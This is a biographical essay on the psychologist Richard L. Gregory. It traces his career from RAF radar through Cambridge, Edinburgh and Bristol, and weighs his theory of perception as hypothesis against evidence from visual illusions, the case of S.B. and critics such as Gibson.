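# Richard L. Gregory (1923–2010): his career in Cambridge, Edinburgh and Bristol, and his views on perception and intelligent machines

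## From RAF radar to a Cambridge laboratory, 1941–1967

Richard Langton Gregory (24 July 1923 – 17 May 2010) was a British experimental psychologist who worked mostly on vision, especially visual illusions. He held that seeing is a kind of informed guessing, in which the brain combines limited signals from the eyes with what it already knows about the world to reach a likely account of the scene. Michael Land and Priscilla Heard (2018), in their Royal Society memoir *Richard Langton Gregory*, call him a pioneer of cognitive psychology and an inventor. He helped to found a university department of machine intelligence in Edinburgh and later a hands-on science centre in Bristol.

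| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1941–47 | Royal Air Force, Signals |
| 1947–50 | Student at Downing College, Cambridge |
| 1950–53 | Researcher, Applied Psychology Unit, Cambridge |
| 1953–67 | Demonstrator, then lecturer, in experimental psychology, Cambridge |
| 1967–70 | Professor of Bionics, Edinburgh |
| 1970–88 | Professor of Neuropsychology, Bristol |
| 1988–2010 | Emeritus professor, Bristol |

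The biographical entry *Gregory, Richard Langton* dates his Cambridge lectureship from 1959, which fits if he spent the earlier years as a demonstrator (a junior teaching post). Much of the record before 1967 is Gregory's own recollection, a good deal of it from interviews he gave in his eighties. He occasionally warned that he might have a number wrong.

### Radar and the bomb site

Gregory's father, an astronomer, was the first director of the University of London Observatory, and as a boy Gregory could freely use a small telescope there. In *Why I got into psychology*, an interview that the online archive Web of Stories recorded in June 2006, he remembered looking at star clusters that flickered in the eyepiece and wondering what was really out there. He came to think of the eye as a tiny telescope, with the same problem of working out what was really there.

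Gregory left school at 17 and joined the RAF's signals branch. Radar gave him a working knowledge of how a receiver picks a real echo out of random electrical noise, and how an automatic gun-aiming system continuously corrects itself by feeding its error back into the controls. He later used both ideas in psychology.

Around the end of the war the Air Ministry posted Gregory to an exhibition on Oxford Street in London, on the bombed site of the John Lewis department store, where he explained radar to visitors. In *The World War II bomb site exhibition*, he recalled housewives who spotted a washer and said they had made it. For security reasons, the small firms doing war work had not known what the others were making, so the exhibition was often these women's first chance to learn what their part was for. He said the experience convinced him that ordinary people could get excited about technology.

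His dates for it don't quite agree. In the interview he put the posting between Germany's surrender and Japan's, in the summer of 1945, but elsewhere he gave 1946. A six-month run that opened that summer would barely have reached 1946. The attendance figure is less certain. His former colleague Tom Troscianko, in the University of Bristol's obituary, *Professor Richard Langton Gregory, 1923 – 2010*, gives "some 4 million visitors in six months" without comment. Gregory gave the same figure but added, "I could be exaggerating." His caution seems wise, since four million visitors in six months would mean about 22,000 a day.

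### Russell and Bartlett

The RAF gave Gregory a scholarship, and in 1947 he entered Downing College, where his father had studied. He read philosophy for two years, then experimental psychology for one. Bertrand Russell, then 76, came to Cambridge one day a week, and Gregory was one of the students who met him for an hour on Thursdays. Gregory recalls in *Cambridge and meeting Bertrand Russell* that Russell mostly wanted to talk about Berlin and the Russians.

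Russell did become animated in one conversation, about John Maynard Keynes's theory of probability. Any calculation that uses evidence to adjust a belief needs a starting belief, and Keynes, as Gregory remembered it, started at 0.5, treating a claim with no evidence at all as equally likely to be true or false. Gregory asked what could justify that, since even odds are also an assumption. Russell argued it through with him and gave him a signed copy of *Human Knowledge*, his new book on how science gets from particular instances to general conclusions.

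The book's subject stayed with Gregory. In *Today's Neuroscience, Tomorrow's History*, a video interview supported by the Wellcome Trust, he said that Russell's interest in arguing from instances led him to think "the brain works like that". He wrote a long early essay on the brain as an induction machine, a device for drawing general rules from examples.

Sir Frederic Bartlett, head of the Cambridge department, was the psychologist who mattered most to Gregory. Decades later, when a magazine asked him for one person who had inspired him, he named Bartlett (Gregory, 2008, *One on One*). In *Sir Frederick Bartlett, memory and perception*, Gregory recalled that in the experiments behind the book *Remembering* (1932), Bartlett had people read a story and then try to remember it a week later and again the week after that. Their versions drifted towards what made sense to them, a tendency Bartlett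 called "effort after meaning".

This was uncommon around 1950. The dominant school, behaviourism, treated an animal or a person as something that responds to stimuli, and left consciousness and meaning out of the science. In a late chapter, *A perception of perception*, Gregory credited Bartlett with freeing his students from this view and teaching them that a stimulus informs behaviour rather than controlling it. Gregory did accept the behaviourists' insistence on objective methods. He also absorbed the ideas of Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist who died in a cycling accident at the end of the war. Craik had suggested that the brain works with internal models of the things around it.

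### Three experiments at the Applied Psychology Unit

Gregory's first job, in 1950, was at the Applied Psychology Unit, a Medical Research Council laboratory that worked on practical problems from government and industry and left its staff time for their own ideas. The Unit soon moved into a country house on the edge of Cambridge. According to Gregory, his colleague Norman Mackworth bought the house over a weekend with his own money and then told the Council, which was furious but eventually paid.

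After the submarine HMS *Affray* sank with everyone aboard in 1951, Bartlett lent Gregory to the naval laboratory at Portsmouth for a year to work on submarine escape. Gregory described the difficulty in Web of Stories' *My early work at the Applied Psychology Unit in Cambridge*. Men left a sunken submarine through the gun tower one at a time, so if one passed out in the tower, everyone behind him was trapped. Each man had to open the lower hatch, climb in, close it, let in oxygen, work the upper hatch and leave the tower drained for the next man. This took 42 operations per man, or about 2,100 for a crew of about 50.

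A man who escaped at once would drown if no ship was nearby. The crew had to sit on the bottom and listen for the propellers of rescue vessels. They had no other way to detect them, because the sonar sat on the bow and tended to break off when the boat hit the seabed. As they waited, the oxygen ran down, carbon dioxide built up, and they became less able to carry out 42 steps in the right order, so they had to judge how long they could safely wait.

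Gregory tested this in a large pressure chamber. Over runs of about ten hours, he lowered the oxygen and raised the carbon dioxide while submariners, 60 of them by his count, went through dummy escapes on a replica of the gear. He needed a record of every action and every mistake. The usual instrument drew pen lines on a moving strip of paper, and a ten-hour run meant measuring a mile of paper with a ruler. So he went back to Cambridge for a month and built a better recorder from a shorthand typing machine, an old RAF clock and a counter like a car's mileometer. The paper stayed still until something happened, and then electromagnets pulled down the keys to print a code for the event beside the time. He called the machine Thoth, after the Egyptian god of language and wisdom, and a small instrument company later manufactured it.

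In Web of Stories' *I helped redesign submarine escapes*, Gregory admitted that he became so absorbed in the recorder that he probably put less effort into the results than he should have. He gave no figure there for the safe waiting time, although that was the question the research was meant to answer. The Navy later redesigned the escape system so that two men left together, which was faster and let one help if the other collapsed. Gregory's group had recommended this, but he said he didn't know whether their work had caused the change.

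His part in the second experiment was to be the subject. William Edmund Hick wanted to know how the time taken to react grows with the number of things one might have to react to. He borrowed his answer from information theory, the new mathematics of communication, which measures uncertainty in bits: one bit is the amount that a choice between two equally likely options settles. For *n* equally likely signals, each with its own response, Hick's relation is

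T = K × log₂(n + 1)

where T is the average reaction time and K is a constant for the person and the task. The extra 1 is usually read as the possibility that no signal has come yet. With one alternative, log₂ 2 is 1 and the time is K. With three, log₂ 4 is 2 and the time is 2K. With seven, log₂ 8 is 3 and the time is 3K. So going from three alternatives to seven costs no more extra time than going from one to three. Hick's 1952 paper put the rate at roughly five bits a second, which makes K about a fifth of a second and the three times about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 seconds.

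The result became one of psychology's few named laws. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, Hick took his data from just two participants, himself and Gregory. Gregory liked to say that he alone finished the course, because Hick gave up when the apparatus fell apart. Later researchers found that practice and the match between signal and response alter the effect, but the basic logarithmic pattern has lasted.

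The third line of work was Gregory's own and came directly from radar. Nerve cells fire partly at random. With the statistician Violet Cane and his assistant Jean Wallace, he asked whether old people see and decide less well because the signal in their nerves has weakened or because this random "neural noise" has risen and masks it. They estimated the noise from the smallest difference people could detect. In *Working on neural noise at the Applied Psychology Unit*, Gregory explained why slowness could be sensible. If the brain adds up evidence over time, the signal grows in proportion to the time spent, but random noise grows only as the square root of that time, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves as the square root of time. Someone whose noise has doubled can restore the old ratio by taking four times as long.

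The argument won the three of them an international prize in 1959. Gregory conceded in his late chapter that the idea "does not seem to be generally accepted now", though he joked that at over 80 he felt thoroughly noise-masked himself.

Electronics also made Gregory suspicious of a common method in brain research, which was to remove a piece of an animal's brain, see what went wrong, and conclude that the piece had been responsible for whatever was lost. He pointed out that a radio may howl when a resistor is removed, but that does not show that the resistor was a "howl inhibitor", because what remains is a different circuit with new properties. He argued that researchers had to know how a system worked before they could interpret the effects of damaging it. He accepted that the problem is milder where the brain consists of separate modules.

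### The Special Senses Laboratory

Gregory moved to the university's psychology department in 1953. When the building it shared with physiology gained a new wing, he got the whole top floor, which he named the Special Senses Laboratory. It had a soundproof room for hearing experiments, a darkroom and his own workshop. The Medical Research Council paid for much of it and, he said, basically let him do what he liked. During his Cambridge years, he also worked out his theory of illusions and, with Wallace, studied S.B., a man who gained his sight at 52.

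The US Air Force, which was interested in the Moon before NASA took the work over, provided more money. An astronaut docking or landing has to judge size, distance and speed by eye, but most of the usual visual cues are missing in space. There is no perspective, and distant things don't look hazier or dimmer as they do through air. A small craft nearby can look the same as a large one far away.

Gregory built an electric railway along the darkened corridor of the laboratory. A rider sat on a carriage that ran towards or away from a lit display, which changed size as the carriage moved. The rig measured size constancy, the tendency of an object to look about the same size even though its image in the eye grows as it comes nearer. Halving the distance to a display of fixed size doubles its image in the eye. To look unchanged, the display would therefore have to shrink by half for a rider with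 no constancy, but not at all for a rider with perfect constancy. The amount it actually had to shrink showed how much the rider's brain was correcting. He also used a large swing to add small forces of acceleration.

In the Wellcome interview, Gregory said the railway had only "a vague sort of relevance" to space travel, but that it also taught him about ordinary vision and that visitors loved riding on it. The Air Force made him an honorary colonel, which got him free flights.

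Gregory also made two optical inventions in these years. One, the solid-image microscope, was designed to show the whole depth of a specimen at once, whereas an ordinary microscope keeps only a thin slice sharp. Troscianko mentions a patent for a vibrating microscope, presumably this one, since the eye merges the slices into a solid object if the focus sweeps up and down through the specimen fast enough. The solid-image microscope won Gregory the Waverley Gold Medal in 1960, according to History of Modern Biomedicine's *Professor Richard Gregory*.

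The telescope camera took far longer. Moving air makes the image in a telescope shiver, and a long exposure blurs it. A patient observer can sometimes see more than a photograph shows by attending only to the moments when the image is still. Gregory wanted a camera that could do the same, and the Air Force wanted sharper pictures of the Moon for choosing a landing site.

Gregory found the method by accident. In *A technique for minimizing the effects of atmospheric disturbance on photographic telescopes*, Gregory (1974) recalled that he was in the darkroom investigating how the two eyes' views differ. He had laid a positive of one view over a negative of the other, and noticed that the least light came through when the two were best aligned. A telescope image disturbed by the atmosphere could be matched against its own negative in the same way.

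The camera first takes a long exposure, which is blurred but shows the main features in their correct average positions. The operator develops it and puts the negative back exactly where it was, so that the live image falls on its own negative. When the air is steady and the image matches, the negative's dark areas block the bright parts of the image and almost no light gets through. More light passes when the image shifts or blurs. A photocell behind the negative measures this light. A half-silvered mirror sends the same image to a second camera, whose shutter opens only when the light reaching the photocell is near its minimum. The final photograph builds up from many of these brief exposures.

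Gregory and a colleague built the first version in six weeks, partly out of his gramophone amplifier, and it worked on the bench. The engineer Stephen Salter then built a proper instrument with a grant from the Royal Society's Paul Fund. The shutter was the hardest part, since it had to open on demand for about a thousandth of a second. Salter used two thin steel strips, each with a small hole, and electromagnets moved the strips until the holes lined up.

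Gregory called the improvement "really dramatic" in bench tests, where a tray of agitated water simulated the atmosphere. In the wet summer of 1966 the team tested the device between clouds on a century-old eight-inch telescope at the Cambridge observatory, and their pictures of the Moon looked sharper with it than without it. But they had taken the two kinds of picture minutes apart, and Gregory admitted that the air might have improved in between. The method also needed the telescope to follow its target almost perfectly for about half an hour, because any steady drift spoiled the match with the negative. Trials on large telescopes in New Mexico and Arizona had the same problem, and in 1972 Gregory was still testing a device to correct the drift. He had worried at the start that the work was not psychology, but by the time he reprinted the paper in 1974 he thought that comparing current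 input with a stored average might be very relevant to it.

When Gregory left Cambridge for Edinburgh in 1967, he had a university lectureship, a fellowship at Corpus Christi College (held since 1962), and his own laboratory with little administration. His book *Eye and Brain* had come out in 1966. He told Web of Stories that his time in Cambridge had been "a sort of perfect life", with free port in the evenings.

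## Perception as hypothesis: the theory, its evidence and its critics

Gregory formed his theory of perception at Cambridge and set it out for general readers a few years later in *Seeing as thinking*, an essay for the Times Literary Supplement (Gregory, 1972). He divided theories of perception into passive and active ones. Passive theories treat the eyes and brain as a clear window through which useful features of the world pass more or less unchanged. In active theories, such as Gregory's, the brain constructs what we see. He thought it did so by informed guessing that relied more on past experience than on current signals.

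He called these constructions "brain fictions", though he didn't mean they were false. Even a fanciful novel has to be mostly true to life or nobody could follow it, and he thought most perceptions were correct in the same way. He also called them hypotheses because, like scientific hypotheses, they go beyond the data, make predictions and sometimes turn out wrong.

### Why the brain has to predict

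Gregory's main argument was that current signals from the senses are too sparse to control behaviour by themselves. People can go on walking or driving through short gaps in what they see, and can even make decisions and change course during the gap. Since no input is arriving, something stored in the brain must be guiding them.

Some of the most important properties of objects, such as solidity, are not in the image in the eye. A person who puts a book on a table still relies on the table being solid. People also step onto floors without testing them. They assume a floor will hold because earlier floors have, and occasionally they are wrong because a floorboard is rotten.

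Nerve signals take time to travel, so the information that reaches the brain is always slightly out of date. Yet a skilled performer may act with no delay, and Gregory argued that this is possible only if the brain acts on a prediction.

Much of this came from Hermann von Helmholtz, the 19th-century German physicist and physiologist, who discovered the delay in nerve signals in 1850 and described perceptions as "unconscious inferences". Many later psychologists disliked the phrase because they thought an inference had to be conscious. Gregory believed that computers capable of inference had answered that objection.

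These arguments make a strong case that memory and prediction guide what people do, but a weaker one that they affect how things look. Someone who steps onto a floor is using knowledge about floors, but the floor might look the same to someone without that knowledge. Gregory needed cases in which stored knowledge changes how something looks, which is why illusions mattered so much to him.

### Gibson's direct perception

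The American psychologist James J. Gibson (1904–1979) denied that the signals are sparse. He and his wife, Eleanor Gibson, had an article in the same issue as Gregory's essay. Gibson thought theorists like Helmholtz were wrong to start from a single still image in a single eye. Animals move through a lit world, and the light reaching them from all directions, which he called the ambient optic array, changes in regular ways as they move.

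Some relations in that light stay constant, and Gibson thought vision picks them up directly. If two posts of equal width stand on an evenly tiled floor, one near and one far, the far post makes a smaller image, but each post covers the same number of tiles at its base. The light therefore contains their relative size, and the viewer doesn't have to work out the distances first. As a person walks, the scene ahead flows outwards from the point they are heading for, so the light also contains their direction of travel.

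Gibson also answered the point about tables by arguing that people see what a surface offers them, which he called its affordances. A level, extended, rigid surface affords support, and people can see that it is rigid because it keeps its shape as they move around it.

His followers also had an answer about timing. In 1976 the psychologist David Lee showed that if an object approaches at a steady speed, dividing the size of its image by the image's rate of growth gives the time left before contact. If the image is growing at a rate of half its current size per second, the object is two seconds away. The observer doesn't need stored knowledge of the object, or to know its size, distance or speed.

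The two sides disagreed first about whether the available light carries enough information for perception. Gregory (1997), in *Knowledge in perception and illusion*, replied that an image in the eye is ambiguous about size, shape and distance, and that no image can show whether something is heavy, hot or poisonous. He also asked how anyone could recognise a telephone without having learned about telephones. Gibson's account works best for explaining how people get around in good light. It explains object recognition much less well, and Lee's calculation doesn't help during a gap when there is no image to measure.

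They also disagreed about illusions. Gibson held that a flat drawing viewed with a still head is a poor source of information, so the errors it causes reveal little about normal seeing. Gregory replied that objects are never ambiguous or paradoxical in themselves, so if people see ambiguity and paradox, perception can't be a simple acceptance of what is there. He agreed with Gibson that pictures are very odd things to look at. In *Perceptual illusions and brain models* (1968), he called all pictures "impossible" because people see them both as flat patterns and as objects in depth. But he thought this made them useful for finding out what rules the brain applies.

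### S.B., who gained his sight at 52

If seeing depends so heavily on past experience, a person with no experience of seeing should see very differently. In the 17th century, William Molyneux asked the philosopher John Locke whether a man born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would know which was which just by looking if he suddenly gained his sight. Both men thought he would not.

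Gregory and Jean Wallace studied a man whose case resembled that of Molyneux's imaginary blind man. *Recovery from Early Blindness* (Gregory and Wallace, 1963) describes S.B. (Sidney Bradford), who was born in 1906 and lost useful sight in both eyes at about ten months. He received corneal grafts at 52, on the left eye in December 1958 and on the right on New Year's Day 1959. Gregory and Wallace read about him in a newspaper, prepared tests in a few days, and first saw him in hospital 48 days after the first operation.

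He could do much more than Gregory and Wallace expected. They watched him walk through a door without feeling for it and name almost any object in the room. He could read a wall clock, because for years he had told the time by touching the hands of a watch with no glass. He could read capital letters, which he had learned by touch at his school for the blind, but not lowercase letters, which the school hadn't taught.

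Other things meant little to him. He couldn't recognise people by their faces or make sense of pictures. Looking down from a window 30 to 40 feet up, he thought he could safely lower himself to the ground by his hands. Buses looked the right length but too high, perhaps because he had often walked the length of a bus but never felt its full height.

Gregory and Wallace gave him twelve tests, including these:

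| Test | Normal result | S.B. |
|---|---|---|
| Zöllner figure: parallel lines crossed by short slanting strokes | Lines don't look parallel | Lines looked parallel |
| Poggendorff figure: a slanting line interrupted by a bar | The two halves look out of line | "All one line" |
| Necker cube: the outline of a transparent cube | Looks deep and reverses from time to time | No depth and no reversal |
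| Four equal men drawn in a receding street | Farther men look larger | First looked smaller, the other three equal |
| Spiral that rotates and then stops | Seems to move the other way for 15–20 seconds | Looked stationary |
| Ishihara test: numbers made of coloured dots | Readable with normal colour vision | Read every number |

They also showed him the Müller-Lyer figure, which has two equal lines, one with fins that open outwards at its ends and one with arrowheads. The line with the open fins normally looks longer. S.B. adjusted one line until the two looked equal, and his four errors were 10, 16.5, 17 and 16. These average 14.9, although the monograph prints 14.12, and ten normal observers averaged 20. (The monograph gives the figures in centimetres, but the device was small enough to hold in the hand, so millimetres seem more likely.)

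S.B. therefore had about three quarters of the normal illusion, and Gregory and Wallace noted that some normal observers have as little. But Gregory (1963), writing in *Nature*, described the illusions as "largely absent" in S.B., and in 1968 he wrote of their "almost total absence". These descriptions are reasonable for some of the drawings but too strong for the Müller-Lyer, which became the main example for his theory.

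Touch helped S.B. to see. At the Science Museum in London, Gregory and Wallace showed him a lathe in a glass case, and he could make out nothing except what he thought was a handle. An attendant opened the case. S.B. ran his hands over the machine with his eyes shut, stepped back, looked, and said, "Now that I've felt it I can see." After that he could identify much of the machine and explain how it worked. Gregory and Wallace were even more struck that S.B., who had learned the shapes of numbers by touch, could now find them by sight among the coloured dots of the Ishihara test.

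This suggests that Molyneux and Locke were too pessimistic about touch. But Molyneux had asked about the first moments of sight, and S.B. had been using his left eye for nearly seven weeks. The surgeon reported that S.B. had recognised chairs and tables as soon as the eye was uncovered. Marius von Senden, a German scholar who had collected 66 earlier cases, disputed this in letters that Gregory and Wallace printed with the monograph. He argued that an intelligent blind man would learn the layout of a hospital room within a day, and that sight probably contributed very little.

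S.B. had also never been completely blind. Gregory and Wallace found school records showing that at nine he could count fingers a metre away. His sister remembered that as a small child he could point roughly to large white objects, though bandages covered his eyes most of the time. By 1957 he could see only the direction of a light with one eye and hand movements with the other. Gregory and Wallace reasonably concluded that he had lived as a blind man, but he had ten months of apparently normal sight as a baby and some sight afterwards.

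As a blind man he had crossed streets alone and gone on long cycle rides with a hand on a friend's shoulder. With sight, he found traffic terrifying and the world drab. Six months after the operation he sometimes sat in the evening without turning on the light, and his workmates teased him because he couldn't read. Gregory and Wallace felt he had lost more than he had gained. They decided not to test him again because he was depressed, so nobody knows whether the illusions grew stronger as he got used to seeing. He died on 2 August 1960, less than 20 months after the first graft.

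Later cases make S.B. look less typical. *Vision Following Extended Congenital Blindness*, a paper in Psychological Science, describes S.R.D., a woman in India who was blind until she was 12. Twenty years after surgery, her vision was not sharp, but she did well on mid- and high-level visual tasks. S.B. was much older when he had surgery and had far less time afterward to learn to see.

A more direct challenge came from Tapan Gandhi and his colleagues, who tested children aged 8 to 16 after surgery for dense congenital cataracts. According to Scientific American's *Illusions in the Formerly Blind*, the children were susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion and the similar Ponzo illusion only 48 hours after the operation. This is strong evidence against the idea that people have to learn these illusions through years of seeing. It removes much of the support Gregory drew from S.B., though it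 doesn't refute his whole theory, since he allowed that some of the brain's knowledge might be inherited.

### Inappropriate constancy scaling

S.B.'s weak response to illusions gave Gregory the idea for his best-known explanation of them. It starts from size constancy, the correction he had measured with his Cambridge railway. The brain has the angle that an object fills in the eye, and needs some estimate of distance to turn that into a size:

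perceived size = image angle × assumed distance

A 10 cm line seen from 50 cm away fills an angle of about 0.2 radians, and 0.2 × 50 gives 10 cm. If a cue in the picture wrongly signals that the line is 10% farther away, at 55 cm, the same angle gives 0.2 × 55, or 11 cm, so the line looks 10% longer although its image hasn't changed. A cue that signals 45 cm would make it look 9 cm long.

An after-image demonstrates the correction for distance. The patch that a bright flash leaves on the retina stays the same size, but the after-image looks almost twice as large on a wall twice as far away. This is called Emmert's law.

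Gregory then pointed out that the Müller-Lyer figures resemble corners drawn in perspective. The line with open fins is like the far corner of a room, where the walls meet the ceiling and floor, and the line with arrowheads is like the near corner of a building. If the brain applies its usual correction for distance, it will stretch the "far" line and shrink the "near" one, so the line with open fins will look longer, as it does in the illusion. In the Ponzo figure, two equal bars lie between converging lines like railway tracks, and the bar that would be farther away looks longer.

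The obvious objection is that these drawings look flat, so the brain should have no reason to correct for distance. Gregory proposed two kinds of scaling. Secondary scaling follows the distance an object appears to have. Primary scaling responds directly to cues such as converging lines, even when the texture of the paper makes the drawing look flat.

He had good evidence for secondary scaling. When people look at a glowing wire cube in the dark, it reverses in depth, and whichever face seems farther away also looks larger. Nothing has changed in the eye, so the change must come from the brain. The evidence for primary scaling was weaker, and he called it only "suggestive". It included the case of S.B. and a report that people who live in houses without corners are less prone to these illusions. He also noted that a straight line drawn across a corner of a Necker cube looks bent in the same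 direction whichever face seems nearer.

In his 1968 paper, Gregory added measurements. He and Linda Townes, working at MIT, made Müller-Lyer figures that glowed in the dark, so that no paper texture was visible. Twenty observers viewed them with one eye and usually saw them as real corners. To measure this apparent depth, the observers used both eyes to place a small light at the same apparent distance as different parts of the figure. They also judged line lengths in ordinary flat drawings. Across a range of fin angles, the apparent depth in the glowing figures correlated with the length error in the flat ones at above 0.9.

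That is an impressive match, but both measurements depend on the angle of the fins. The fins could affect apparent depth and apparent length without one causing the other. Gregory's reports about the glowing figures also don't quite agree. In 1963 he wrote that the distortions generally shrank or disappeared without the background, but in 1968 he wrote that they were still present.

R. H. Day, and separately Humphrey and Morgan, published replies to the theory in *Nature* in 1965. The main objection, as a researcher interviewed in *The Psychologist* pointed out, is that the Müller-Lyer illusion still works with circles or squares at the ends of the lines. A circle doesn't look like the corner of a room, so there seems to be no perspective to trigger the correction.

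Fellows (1967) kept the fins 160 mm apart and shortened the line between them so that it no longer touched them. When the line was between 40 and 100 mm long, the illusion reversed, and the line between the ingoing fins looked longer. This is another problem for Gregory's theory, which doesn't obviously predict a reversal, since the fins still point the same way. Fellows suggested that there were two opposing effects. Day later proposed a rival explanation, "conflicting cues", in which the brain compromises between the length of the line and the length of the whole figure. This easily explains the versions of the illusion that have circles or squares instead of fins.

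In defence of his theory, Gregory and J. P. Harris reported in 1975 that the distortions vanish when people see the figures as three-dimensional corners. This fits the theory well, because the extra distance is then real and the correction is right, but the finding doesn't explain the circles. Perspective may contribute to the ordinary figure, but something else must produce at least part of the illusion. In 1997 Gregory still wrote that the Müller-Lyer and similar figures "seem to be due to perspective, or other depth cues".

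### The café wall

Gregory thought that only some illusions come from misused knowledge. In his 1972 essay, he compared the brain to a slide rule, a ruler-like calculating device. A slide rule may give a wrong answer because it is badly made, or because someone uses a good one in the wrong way for the problem. He called the first kind of error physiological and the second cognitive. A bright light, whatever its source, leaves an after-image because it fatigues the retina. A cognitive error should depend on what object the brain takes the pattern to be.

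His best example of a physiological error came from a café near his Bristol laboratory. Steve Simpson, a member of the laboratory, noticed that the mortar lines between the café's rows of dark and light tiles seemed to converge, although they were parallel. Each row was shifted sideways from the next, so that half of each dark tile faced a light one. All the lines were parallel or at right angles, so perspective could not have caused the illusion.

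Gregory and Heard (1979), in *Border locking and the Cafe Wall illusion*, built an adjustable version of the illusion. They made the light tiles from a material that reflects light straight back, like cat's eyes on a road, and the dark tiles from white paper, which looked dark beside it. Five observers viewed it with one eye from two metres away and set a pair of wires to match the apparent slope. The illusion disappeared when the tiles were equally bright. It weakened as the mortar got wider, and very little remained above about 6 mm at that distance. It also occurred only when the mortar's brightness was roughly between that of the light and dark tiles.

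The café wall illusion depends closely on brightness and the thickness of the mortar, which it should not do if it came from a mistake about what the wall is. Gregory and Heard proposed that the visual system handles brightness and colour separately and keeps them aligned at edges by locking the edges to changes in brightness. On their account, where a dark tile faces a light one across a thin line of mortar, the two edges are pulled towards each other. This happens along only half of each tile, so each tile looks slightly wedge-shaped, and the small wedges add up to a long one.

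The explanation has gaps. In an older version of the pattern the mortar is as black as the dark tiles, so there is no neutral strip to pull edges across, yet people still see the slope. Gregory and Heard also had to assume that white areas get pulled into black ones. They left open whether the locking happens in the eye or the brain, and even whether inappropriate size scaling helps to join the small wedges together. In *Café Wall Illusion*, Bach quotes an explanation based on cells in the visual cortex but admits that he doesn't understand how the tilt arises.

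### Knowledge and the hollow face

By 1997 Gregory had sorted illusions by four kinds of cause. His examples of distortions show the difference:

| Cause | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Optics | Mirage | Air bends the light before it reaches the eye |
| Nerve signals | Café wall | The signalled positions of edges shift |
| General rules | Müller-Lyer | A rule about perspective is applied to a flat drawing |
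| Knowledge of objects | Size–weight illusion | The smaller of two equal weights feels heavier, because larger things usually weigh more |

He admitted that some of these placings were controversial and that reliable tests for them hardly existed yet.

His most persuasive evidence that knowledge of objects shapes perception was the hollow-face illusion. The inside of a mask looks like a normal face that bulges outwards, even though the shading and the difference between the two eyes' views show that it is hollow. With both eyes open, the illusion lasts until the viewer is about a metre away. It is weaker when the mask is upside down, which suggests that familiarity with faces matters, although people have a milder tendency to see any object as bulging outwards.

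The hollow mask is harder for Gibson's view to explain than a line drawing is, because the mask is a real object and the illusion persists when the viewer moves around. The face then seems to turn the wrong way.

The illusion also persists in people who know that the mask is hollow. This may seem to contradict a theory in which perception depends on knowledge, but Gregory replied that the knowledge used in seeing is largely separate from what people consciously know. Perception has to work in a fraction of a second, and if beliefs controlled it, people would be blind to anything they didn't expect. His reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since an experimenter can't find out what knowledge the visual system uses just by asking people.

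The physiologist Horace Barlow preferred to explain such effects by regularities in the signals from the eyes. Gregory accepted this for general features such as edges but not for particular objects such as faces. He also pointed out that more nerve fibres run down from the cortex to the main relay station for vision than run up to it from the eyes.

Two years later, Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published a computer model that gave such downward connections a specific function. In the model, higher visual areas send down predictions, and lower areas send back only the errors. This approach, known as predictive coding, expresses the idea of perception as prediction mathematically. But the model only predicts patterns of nerve activity, while Gregory made the much stronger claim that the brain forms a hypothesis about a table or a face.

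## Edinburgh, 1967–1970, and his views on intelligent machines

Gregory moved to Edinburgh in 1967 hoping to test ideas about seeing by turning them into computer programs, much as Rao and Ballard later did. The computers he had turned out to be far too weak for this.

In his Wellcome interview, Gregory said the Cambridge physiologists knew a great deal about the eye, the ear and how nerves carry signals, but avoided the brain because it was too hard to experiment on. He wanted to know the brain's strategies more than the details of its components. He thought that if people could program a computer to see and make decisions, they would find out how the brain did it. He later called this naive. He also said he left Cambridge because physiologists had a higher social standing than psychologists and he was fed up with being "pecked on the top of the head by superior birds".

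He overstated the gap a little. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, working in the United States, had been recording from single cells in the visual cortex since the late 1950s, and had found cells that respond to edges at particular angles. But knowing what single cells respond to doesn't explain how the brain recognises a table, which was the sort of thing Gregory wanted to understand.

### The brain as an engineering problem

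In the same line of thought, Gregory used the example of a howling radio to argue against experiments that remove part of a brain. Removing any one of several resistors can make a radio howl, so nobody can tell from the howl what a particular resistor did. Gregory told Web of Stories that he first made this argument at an early meeting on what became artificial intelligence, at the National Physical Laboratory. He remembered it as his first paper, although a reference list for his 1968 lecture includes an article of his from 1953. He developed the argument in "The Brain as an Engineering Problem", a chapter in a 1961 book on animal behaviour.

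In 2006 he applied the argument to brain scanners, which show regions becoming more active while someone sees or thinks. He accepted that functions such as vision have rough locations in the brain, but argued that knowing a region is active during a task doesn't explain what the region contributes.

Researchers who study brain damage have a partial answer. If one patient can't recognise faces but can recognise objects, and another has the opposite problem, the two abilities must depend on at least partly different machinery. This is much better evidence than one patient with one symptom, but it doesn't explain how either ability works, so Gregory's main point still holds. He proposed understanding the machine first, and one way to do that is to build it.

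### A department with no laboratory

Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist and fellow of the same Cambridge college, first tried to start a brain institute in Cambridge. Gregory told Web of Stories that the university was already starting two new subjects, one of them ethology (the study of animal behaviour), and wouldn't take on a third. They tried Brighton next, but that failed "for various reasons".

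Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, was already working on intelligent machines in Edinburgh. In 1963, while he was Reader in Surgical Science, he had set up a small research group in a flat at 4 Hope Park Square. According to Howe's *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007), Michie persuaded the two Cambridge men to join him. Gregory gave more of the credit to Michael Swann, the head of the university. The university created the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in October 1966, and Gregory arrived the following year. He described it as the first such department in Europe.

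The department had three main groups. Michie ran the Experimental Programming Unit, Longuet-Higgins the Theoretical Section, and Gregory the Bionics Research Laboratory. Bionics then meant studying living systems for principles that could be used in machines. Gregory also had to chair the whole department, which he said had 60 academics and "lots and lots of money".

According to Gregory, the Church of Scotland offered the department a large deconsecrated church, but withdrew the offer after hearing about plans for a robot. The thought of a robot walking up the aisle "was just too much". Swann found them an army building instead and promised to have the soldiers out in six months, but Gregory said in 2006 that the soldiers were still there.

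Times Higher Education's *Richard Gregory, 1923-2010* (2010) gives a slightly different account of the church, in which the laboratory was there before it lost permission. Gregory said the plans collapsed and left them with no laboratory. His account is first-hand, but he told it as a funny story almost 40 years later.

### Freddy

The robot that worried the Church was the first version of Freddy, which Ambler (2009), in *Robot memories*, dates to 1969 and places at Hope Park Square. The robot stayed in one place on a round platform, three feet across, which rested on three steel balls. Small wheels under the robot moved the platform beneath it. It had two bumpers with switches for detecting obstacles, and a television camera that pointed down into a mirror set at 45 degrees. Researchers used it to develop a program that could learn to recognise irregular objects. Jean Hayes, Michie's partner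 at the time, called it "the arthritic Lady of Shallot", after Tennyson's heroine, who sees the world only in a mirror.

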